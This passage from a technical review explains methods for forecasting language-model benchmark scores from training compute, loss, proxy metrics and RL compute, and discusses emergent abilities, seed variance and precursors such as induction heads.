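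-ln Q = E + K · B^κ / C^(bκ)

and this is again the compute law, with α = bκ. Any error in the forecast of -ln G passes through the exponent κ. If κ were 1.5, for example, a 10% overestimate of -ln G would become a 15% overestimate of the term that shrinks with compute.

On MATH, κ settled over only about two orders of magnitude, while the compute law's α settled over three, which is also evidence against the stability being general.

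It is unclear why the law works, because a problem usually has many correct solutions and G depends on only one of them. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this puzzle and ask whether the relationship would still hold if developers optimised for it. The formula as they write it is also odd, because it averages the probabilities of whole solutions, so a few short solutions would determine almost the whole average. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 20-token solution has a probability of about one in a million and a 100-token solution about 8 × 10^-31.

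The law is more useful once a model or checkpoint exists. Computing G takes one pass over each solution, while measuring pass@k at large k takes thousands of sampled answers per problem. A developer could therefore use the law to estimate pass@10,000 during training with a tiny fraction of the compute.

### Proxy metrics

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extends the idea from one probability to 80 measures. The researchers run a model on a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. At each token, they record ten quantities, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable ones, or how evenly the model spreads its probability. They average each quantity over the solution in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain.

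For the OLMo-3-7B forecasts described earlier, the mean error was 0.024 (2.4 percentage points) with proxy metrics, 0.055 with compute and 0.059 with general loss. Proxy metrics gave the best forecast on five benchmarks, general loss on three and compute on two. The largest error with proxy metrics was 6.9 points, while compute and general loss each missed one benchmark by about 13 points.

The test provides little evidence about the compute law, because it follows a single model and its compute baseline was a different curve. For each benchmark, the researchers also picked the measure from the library of 80 that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints. This is legitimate because it doesn't use the final score, but the other methods had no comparable selection step.

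The paper's main text also does not make clear whether the researchers forecast the proxy's final value or measured it on the finished model. If they measured it, the 2.4 points do not include the error of forecasting the proxy. A separate experiment suggests that this error can be small. On six reasoning benchmarks, power laws fitted to the first 350,000 steps predicted the proxies at about four times that compute, with an average error of 3% of the proxies' range over training. The accuracy test extrapolated much further, to eighteen times the compute.

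### Grouping problems by difficulty

In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), researchers at ByteDance used the success rate on selected problems as the intermediate measure. They grouped problems whose success rates change with compute in similar ways and excluded those on which small models show no progress or behave irregularly. They then extrapolated the success rate of each remaining group and converted the results into a score for the whole benchmark. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the mean error over eight benchmarks was 1.36 percentage points.

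Averaging easy and hard problems together bends the curve, and grouping the problems addresses this. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard problem, fitting each separately would have given the right forecast, because each follows the compute law exactly. OpenAI's difficulty buckets for GPT-4 had the same advantage.

The weak point is converting the group forecasts into a score for the whole benchmark. The excluded problems still count towards that score, and the small models provide little evidence about when larger ones will start to solve them, so the forecaster has to assume a relationship between the score on the predictable problems and the score on the full benchmark. An error of 1.36 points suggests that the assumption held well for this model, but this is a single target, and a forecast for a benchmark with more unsolved problems would depend more heavily on the assumption.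 The grouping also depends on accurate success rates, so each problem needs enough sampled answers to show its trend.

### Models with equal loss

Two-stage forecasts assume that a given loss corresponds to a given success rate, however the model reached that loss. The 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that this is roughly true as long as the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call it the perplexity-capability correspondence. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.)

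One test compared small models, of up to 134 million parameters, with two different placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network in a stable range. On several easy benchmarks, the relationship between accuracy and loss followed the same trend for both designs, although one was much harder to train well.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on a limited body of text. Some models trained on each document once, while others trained on the documents repeatedly or also on paraphrases written by another model. When they plotted mean accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on one curve. The models were too weak for GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, so they measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy and again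 found a single curve.

The result for paraphrases is a little surprising, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicates from the training data shifted the curve slightly. One possible reason is that the paraphrases came from the same documents and so covered the same subjects. Averaging over benchmarks can also hide small shifts in different directions.

The correspondence between loss and benchmark score is weaker across models trained on unrelated data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranks 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss on general web text and benchmark score averaged only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orders. A combination of proxy metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks that were not used to select it. The models also differed in post-training, so data is not the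 only possible cause of the weak correlation.

#### What a forecaster gains

The main benefit of forecasting through loss is that runs with different token-to-parameter ratios can share one link from loss to success rate. Two models with the same compute but different ratios can have different losses, so the link can predict different success rates for them, while the compute law must predict the same rate for both. Runs with different architectures or learning rates can also help fit the link, provided that they use the same data. Forecasters can therefore reuse old experiments that they would have to discard in a direct forecast.

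A developer comparing two designs may not need a benchmark forecast. If both use the same data and one reaches every loss with less compute, it should also reach every capability with less compute, even if nobody can predict the loss at which a capability will appear.

However, a larger model normally reaches a lower loss than any of the small runs, so no earlier model has the same loss to compare it with. The forecaster still has to extrapolate the relationship between loss and benchmark success, and for some benchmarks that relationship is not smooth.

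Predicting the loss can also be difficult. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64, the pattern was clear, but they needed 256 to extrapolate accurately. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

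Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Several independent fits, each to 128 runs at four sizes, agreed near the data but gave widely different values for the irreducible loss. At the steepest point of the link in the earlier example, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted success rate by 1.5 percentage points, so disagreements like these could make a two-stage forecast badly wrong.

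### Choosing a method

The compute law is the sensible starting point when the planned model has the same recipe and ratio as the small runs and those runs already score clearly above chance. It has the fewest constants, works for generated answers as well as multiple choice, and did best in the only direct comparison on a common set of models trained at many scales.

A two-stage forecast is more attractive when the available runs have different ratios, or when their success rates are too low to fit but their loss on correct answers is falling steadily. The forecaster then needs some stronger models to establish the link between loss and success rate. These can be older models, and Meta used Llama 2 this way. Different training data may shift the link, though, so it is worth checking whether old and new models with the same loss have similar success rates.

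Grouping problems by difficulty is worth the extra sampling if the small models solve some problems regularly and others never. It is less suitable when nearly all the problems are still too hard for them, because most of the final score would then depend on how results from a few problems are converted to the whole set.

Reference likelihoods and proxy metrics are best for monitoring a run already under way, when the developer can measure them on each new checkpoint. Proxy metrics are also promising for choosing training data, where general loss is a poor guide. In one test, a single proxy computed on very small models ranked more than 85% of pairs of data sets in the same order as the benchmark scores of 1-billion-parameter models did, using about one hundred-thousandth of the compute.

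If there are enough runs for a backtest, the forecaster can test both a direct and a two-stage forecast at the planned extrapolation distance. The two-stage backtest must use a forecast of the held-out model's loss, not its measured loss, or the two-stage method will look more accurate than it could be before the model is trained.

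## Why forecasts of discrete capabilities break

Benchmarks usually mark each answer as right or wrong, so a model can improve steadily at a task for a long time before its score changes. A common cause of this delay is long answers in which every step has to be right, and the compute law still forecasts scores well in that case. Its forecasts are poor when the score depends on more than progress towards the right answer, and it can't forecast the score at all while every small model is still guessing.

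### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples from earlier work. On simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not jump until 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing up to about 10^22 FLOP, but much better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. The researchers concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities.

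A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled as emergent on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability. BIG-bench often applies several rules to the same task, and the jumps were mostly absent under the others, so the figure doesn't just reflect how many tasks used those two rules.

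The team then tested GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped for the longer answers, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above zero. They could query only four models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so even gradual improvement between the last two would look sudden.

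Wei and colleagues had considered whether all-or-nothing scoring explains the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were near chance. But they called this explanation incomplete at best, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answers. They also could not use the smooth loss to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

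Hu and colleagues objected that switching to a smoother metric does not explain why the metric people care about rises suddenly. A forecaster still needs a way to convert a smoothly changing count of wrong digits into a success rate.

### What the logarithm repairs

For long answers, the compute law provides that conversion. Suppose an answer takes 10 steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the answer. Then Q = p^10 and

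-ln Q = -ln(p^10) = 10 · (-ln p)

If each step follows the compute law with E = 0, so that -ln p = A / C^α, then -ln Q = 10A / C^α. On a plot of ln(-ln p) and ln(-ln Q) against log compute, the line for the whole answer has the same slope as the line for one step and lies ln 10 ≈ 2.30 above it.

When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the success rate Q rises from 3% to 35%. Both -ln p and -ln Q fall by a factor of 3.4, which takes about 58 times the compute if α = 0.3. The table extends the example in both directions.

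| Relative compute | One step right | All ten steps right | ln(-ln Q) for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24% | 0.00007% | 2.65 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 0.08% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 70% | 2.8% | 1.27 |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 91% | 41% | -0.11 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 64% | -0.80 |

The third column appears to show a sudden ability, while the fourth falls by 0.69 from each row to the next. The forecaster still has to measure the low success rates, which requires drawing many samples, as PassUntil does.

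An irreducible term also grows with the number of steps. If a model's error rate per step never falls below 1%, its success rate can't exceed about 90% on a ten-step task or 37% on a hundred-step task.

The example assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues also assumed independence in 2023 and admitted in a footnote that it is untrue. For instance, if a model that misreads a problem gets every step wrong, mistakes cluster and Q is higher than p^10. Neither assumption is needed to write Q as a product, though. If p is instead the probability of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right, Q is exactly the product of these probabilities, which can differ from step to step, as in the earlier derivation from token losses.

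The line stays straight only if every step in an answer improves at the same rate. Hu and colleagues prove in general that if the exponents differ, the easy gains come first and the slowest-improving step eventually dominates the sum of negative logs, so the line flattens. Many-step answers can therefore explain why an ability looks sudden on an ordinary plot, but not why a task would improve faster than the straight line.

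### Tasks that speed up

Some tasks improve faster than the line predicts. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from four examples, using 20 questions per task. On five tasks, the plot of ln(-ln Q) against log model size bent downwards, which means the exponent grew with scale. They could not classify the other three because the smallest models never succeeded.

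One hypothesis is that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that can each solve the task, and that success depends on the best one. For example, a crude circuit might give -ln Q = 4 · C^(-0.05) and a better one -ln Q = 40 · C^(-0.4).

| Relative compute | Crude circuit | Better circuit | The model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | almost 0 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
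| 1,000 | 5.9% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 37% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 11% | 67% | 67% |

A compute law fitted to models with a relative compute of up to 100 would fit perfectly but forecast a success rate of 8% at a relative compute of 10,000, where the true rate is 37%. Residual plots would not show the problem, because the better circuit has no effect on the scores until it overtakes the crude one.

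A curve based on two circuits fit the five tasks better than a straight line did, but it also has more constants, and Hu and colleagues call their check of the hypothesis superficial. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging easy and hard questions before taking the logarithm makes the exponent grow, as in the earlier two-problem benchmark. The team assumed that the questions in each set differ little in difficulty, since people wrote each set by hand to test one skill. Fitting each question separately would test this assumption.

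### Wrong options in multiple choice

A model can become more confident in the right option on a multiple-choice question and still answer incorrectly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how this happens in five model families on twelve benchmarks.

The score starts as the log probability the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written. Taking the exponential turns this into a probability. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise. For each question, the researchers measured how closely each quantity followed pretraining compute across a model family. The table shows how many ARC-Challenge questions had a rank correlation above 0.75.

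| Score on a question | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Correct option's share among the listed options | About 40% |
| Accuracy | Fewer still |

Predictability drops sharply when the calculation includes the wrong options. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if a single wrong option gets the remaining 0.6.

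More compute can lower accuracy for a while. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 while that of a wrong option rises from 0.00005 to 0.002, the model goes from right to wrong even though it gives the correct option ten times more probability. Such cases are plausible because the researchers found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

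A smoother score does not solve the problem. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in each option's share of the probability, was about as weakly related to compute as the correct option's share. It removes the cut-off between right and wrong answers but still depends on the wrong options' shares.

These correlations are for single questions, and the average over a benchmark may be much steadier. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the shifts between options do not cancel out in an average, because their effect on accuracy depends on how close each wrong option is to the right one. Even so, Krajewski and colleagues forecast six multiple-choice benchmarks to within 0.5 to 3 points, using only runs from one training recipe that scored clearly above chance. The shifts probably harm forecasts most for individual questions, for small benchmarks, and around the point where a model first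 gives the right options more probability than the wrong ones.

A forecaster could also try to model the wrong options by fitting a separate curve to every option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this but leave open whether anyone can fit and extrapolate such curves accurately.

### Scores that fall before they rise

The compute law cannot describe a score that gets worse and then recovers. The predicted success rate can only rise when A and α are positive, and it can only fall if A is negative instead. For example, -ln Q = 1 - 0.5 · C^(-0.3) gives success rates of 61%, 47% and 42% at a relative compute of 1, 10 and 100, and approaches 37% as compute grows.

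OpenAI saw such a case with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had declined as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. The falling scores gave no sign that a reversal was coming or at what scale it would occur. GPT-4 probably differed from the older OpenAI models in more than compute, so scale alone may not explain the recovery.

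### When every small model is guessing

Scores that stay flat as training compute grows can be a misleading guide to how larger models will perform. One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, even at their largest sizes, which took around 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was responsible and proposed trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored above chance.

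The flat part of the accuracy curve contains little information about performance at larger scales. A model with a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.5% on a four-option benchmark has an ordinary accuracy of 25.4%. On 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.4 points, so the model is indistinguishable from one that guesses. Smaller models in the same family are even closer to 25%. Under the compute law, a hundred times the compute would raise accuracy to 45% if α = 0.3 and to 69% if α = 0.5. The small models' scores are consistent with either outcome, and also with no improvement at all.

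Asking more questions would help in principle, but the number needed is impractical. Distinguishing 25.4% from 25% at two standard errors takes about 50,000 questions, and estimating the slope takes many more. Repeated sampling does not solve this as it does for written answers, because chance successes greatly outnumber real ones. The only practical remedies are to use an intermediate measure such as loss or an easier version of the benchmark, as described earlier.

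### Thresholds in the loss

Loss does not always give an earlier signal. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Scores improved smoothly as loss fell on eight of them. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of all sizes scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

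The researchers checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice, which also stayed flat before the threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that a lower Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

The case for a real threshold is weaker for GSM8K. Du and colleagues show the alternative metrics only for the two multiple-choice tests. Ordinary scoring can also miss very low success rates, like those researchers found in the Pythia models through heavy sampling, so some of the apparent threshold on GSM8K may come from too few samples.

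One explanation for the threshold on MMLU is that a model must first learn to answer with the letter of an option. But Du and colleagues found no threshold on RACE, a reading test with a similar question format. They suspect this is because RACE is easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer.

A known loss threshold would make forecasting easier, but the compute needed to reach it is sensitive to small errors in its value. Suppose a model family's loss is 2.5 at 10^21 FLOP, its irreducible loss is 1.7, and its reducible loss falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.15. To reach a threshold of 2.2, the reducible loss has to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, which takes about 23 times the compute. If the threshold were 2.15 instead, it would take about 46 times. Finding the threshold also requires first training models past it, and the value applies only to this data and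 tokenizer, because both affect the loss.

### Differences between random seeds

Forecasts usually assume that a second training run with the same recipe would give nearly the same score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) shows that runs can instead fall into two separate groups, one that has learned a skill and one that has not.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs clustered at high and low accuracy, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen the ability appear suddenly, although with a different choice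 of seeds, accuracy rose in an almost straight line across the same sizes.

These results do not fully support either side of the dispute over emergence. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule did not create them. But the jump in a single series of models did not mark the smallest model that could learn the task. Some runs succeeded once the networks had three layers, well below the depth at which most runs did.

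Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain many language models, so they took models from the public Qwen2.5 family, randomly reinitialized the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training. They trained 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the versions split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with 10% MMLU questions, but they also split into two groups when trained with fewer.

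If runs split like this, a correct forecast of the average can still be useless to a developer who can afford only one run. Suppose 60% of runs at the planned size would score 80% and the rest 2%. The average is 49%, but the developer's model will miss that forecast by about 31 or 47 points. A more useful forecast would give both outcomes and the probability of each. Estimating that probability takes many runs at several sizes, while most fits of the compute law use one run per size.

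The split can also make an average score fall as models grow. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy declined over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. This may explain some reported cases of inverse scaling, but nobody has trained enough large models to check.

The evidence is weaker for full-scale pretraining than for the small transformers, because resetting two parts of a trained network differs from training one from scratch, and the MMLU split partly reflects whether a model answered in the right format. Scoring format and content separately might remove much of that split.

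### How common irregular scaling is

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues examined how often such problems occur. They plotted performance against pretraining loss for the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly along the expected line. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

Small changes in the experiment could move a task from one group to another. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three scaled differently. CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but improved steadily in the second, and one known difference is that the first used fewer answer options. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

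The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on C4 looked better or worse than models trained on another web collection depending on whether the researchers measured loss on C4 or on computer code. This is a problem for two-stage forecasts, but not for the compute law, which doesn't use loss.

The 39% is therefore not a success rate for the compute law. The law's S-shaped curve could fit at least some of the tasks on which scores rose suddenly. Neither method would work for the tasks without a trend or those on which scores fell or changed direction.

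Krajewski and colleagues at Apple provide the best available counterevidence, with an average error of 2.0 points on twelve benchmarks. They used one carefully tuned recipe, covered a wide range of compute and excluded runs near chance, and their benchmarks were mostly well-known tests on which larger models do better. The two findings are compatible if many benchmarks become predictable only under such conditions. Tuning may be an important condition. In their 2026 follow-up, Lourie and colleagues argue that tuning problems can hide how loss scales in small models, and that benchmark forecasts inherit and compound these problems. They add that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not remove it.

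### Bends beyond the data

In several of these failures, the curve follows one trend across the small models and another beyond them. The broken neural scaling law described earlier can represent such a change, but it can't determine where the change happens from the small models alone.

The curve's constant d sets the compute at which it bends. When compute C is well below d, the bend changes the varying part of the curve by a fraction of about c₁ · f · (C/d)^(1/f), where c₁ is the change in the exponent and f controls how gradual the bend is. With c₁ = 0.3 and f = 0.5, the change is 1.6% at a third of d, 0.15% at a tenth and 0.0015% at a hundredth. A score of 50% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the last two effects are far too small to measure. Many values of d therefore fit the small models' results equally well but give different forecasts, which is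 probably why Apple's runs could not determine d.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues tested their curve on sparse parity, a task in which a network has to find the 4 relevant inputs among 40. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then learns. The curve extrapolated this behaviour accurately, which shows that a long flat start does not always rule out a forecast. But every point in the fit was an average over more than 100 seeds. Even in a noise-free simulation, equivalent to averaging over unlimited runs, the curve could predict what followed a bend only if the fitted points came close enough to it.

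Language-model developers cannot average results over a hundred random seeds at each model size, so they need data from closer to the bend than a study that can. Even with perfect data, a fitted curve cannot predict a bend that its formula leaves out, so anyone who fits a formula with one bend is assuming that there isn't a second.

### Forecasting from inside the model

Changes inside a network may signal a new capability earlier than its scores do. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a model capable of induction predicts B the next time it reads A. Transformers do this with attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. A simpler head that attends to the previous token usually forms before induction appears.

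Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds and raised an alarm when a model's previous-token head passed a fixed strength. The models acquired induction in nearly the same order as their alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training needed to acquire it. An alarm based on training loss predicted the order just as well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

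Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 with every seed, so a constant guess at the midpoint would never have missed by more than 875 steps. The forecasts were considerably more precise. Howe used half the runs to set intervals 300 steps wide, and these contained the result in all 15 of the other runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals also contained the result in 10 out of 10 new runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

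Howe then looked for conditions that would break the rule. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at roughly step 5,950. This rule succeeded in all five further test runs at a new learning rate.

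False alarms were a more serious problem. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The simple alarm went off in all ten. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement on repeated text, but designing the combined alarm required knowing how the ability works.

Unlike the compute law, this forecast predicts when an ability will appear during a run already in progress, not whether a larger model will have it or how high it will score. The controlled tests covered one ability in very small models trained on artificial languages. In three public model families, Pythia and two generations of OLMo, the previous-token head also formed before induction, but there are too few runs, and the checkpoints are too far apart, to test the timing for individual seeds.

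According to Howe, most abilities that worry developers of the largest models have no known precursor, and finding one requires detailed study of a network's internals. Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, but a frontier developer usually has only one run.

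## Applying the forecast to released models

A developer forecasting its own next model knows C and can keep the data and recipe fixed, while someone studying released models often has to guess C and compare models trained in different ways. Published scores also depend on training after pretraining and on how long each model reasons before it answers. Some of these differences only change A, α or E in the compute law, but others require adding a second input to the law.

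### Unknown compute and unequal families

Companies often don't disclose the numbers needed to calculate C. According to *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's model Muse Spark, Meta has not released the model's parameter count, architecture or training data. Outsiders can only estimate such a model's compute from indirect clues.

A absorbs any error in C that is the same for every model. Independent errors are worse, because they move points sideways and flatten the fitted line. If the true values of log₁₀ C have a standard deviation of 1 across the models and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the fitted α will be about 8% too low. An error in the target model's compute matters more. If α = 0.3 and E = 0, a 50% forecast should have been 38% if the model really used a third of the estimated compute, and 61% if it used three times as much.

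Model families also differ in how much they gain from the same compute. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company reports that its new pretraining recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. If a new recipe achieves with C what the old one achieved with gC, then

-ln Q = E + A / (gC)^α = E + (A / g^α) / C^α

so A falls by a factor of g^α. With g = 10 and α = 0.3, A halves, and a success rate of 25% becomes 50% if E = 0. If the saving grows with scale, α rises as well. Meta does not say which capabilities it compared, so a forecaster can't assume that the same factor applies to every benchmark.

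When one curve is fitted to several model families, gains from better training recipes can be mistaken for gains from compute. Suppose an old family has models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and a newer one has models at 10^23 and 10^24. Both have α = 0.2, but the newer family needs only a tenth of the compute to reach the same score. A single line fitted to all four models gives α = 0.28. A forecast from that line assumes that recipes will keep improving as fast as they did between the two families.

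### Training after pretraining

Released models have usually gone through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to teach the model to follow instructions. Suppose a pretrained model finds the right answer with probability exp(-A/C^α), but only a fraction f of its answers are in a form that the marking program accepts. Then

-ln Q = -ln f + A / C^α

and the format failures act as an irreducible term. If fine-tuning raises f from 0.6 to 0.98, E falls from 0.51 to 0.02. Fine-tuning that improves the answers themselves would lower A, and it would also change α if larger models benefited more.

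Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to include. In RL, the model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, for example because a program has checked that they are correct. Its compute, written R here, can grow while C stays the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. They fitted the success rate to R with a sigmoid:

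Q = Q₀ + (Q_max - Q₀) / (1 + (R_half / R)^s)

Q₀ is the success rate before RL and Q_max is the ceiling. R_half is the RL compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. In the paper's best recipe s was about 2, so a run makes 90% of its possible gain by the time its RL compute reaches three times R_half.

In the main test, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to solve mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted its success rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The ceiling on the success rate depended on the training recipe. For example, using higher numerical precision in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in the team's earlier baseline. These forecasts cover only the rest of a run already under way, and the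 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted the same sigmoid and a straight line in log R to results on other benchmarks. They used the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The two curves were almost identical over the fitted range. Beyond it, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off. As with the irreducible term E, the early data were not enough to determine which would happen.

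RL can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, as Cheng and colleagues often found on mathematics benchmarks at k = 1,024. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised both pass@1 (from 3.8% to 9.9%) and pass@1,024 (from 34% to 51%). A single change in A can't describe both patterns, so each k needs its own forecast.

#### Linking pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted a law that includes both stages. They pretrained models on records of human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Their formula is

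Q = f(L) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(R / R_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, f(L) is the success rate at a reference amount of RL compute, and g(N, D) is the gain from each tenfold increase in R. Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always did better after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in size. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

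A forecaster can't just add pretraining and RL compute, because pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. But if every model receives the same RL budget, a law that uses only pretraining compute, C, may still work with different constants. The formula that covers both stages has no ceiling, and Shen and colleagues found that it failed on easy puzzles once the stronger models approached a perfect score.

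The choice of measure can matter as much in RL as in pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind's Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games. They could extrapolate Elo ratings, which depend on how often one network outscores another, over up to a hundredfold increase in compute, but the average game score did not extrapolate well. These were not language models, so the hundredfold range is weak evidence of how far RL forecasts for language models can reach.

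### Reasoning at the time of use

A model can also score higher by reasoning for longer, without more training. Muse Spark has three reasoning modes, so its score on a benchmark can take three different values for the same C. If the extra effort consists of k independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct one, k can serve as the second input, as in the Apple formula described earlier. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) takes this approach, choosing model size, training tokens and k together within fixed budgets for training and use.

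Pass@k is the wrong measure for one long chain of reasoning or a vote among several answers, because a model may find the right answer and still submit a different one. A forecaster must either fix the amount of reasoning or measure how it affects the score. That amount can also change during RL. Meta reports that when it penalised long reasoning, Muse Spark first reasoned for longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again.

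### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to combine model families that differ in efficiency. They collected benchmark scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. They then reduced each model's scores to three capability factors with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that retain the most variation. The three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

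Within each family, the factors S rose roughly in a straight line with log compute:

S = θ · log C + ν

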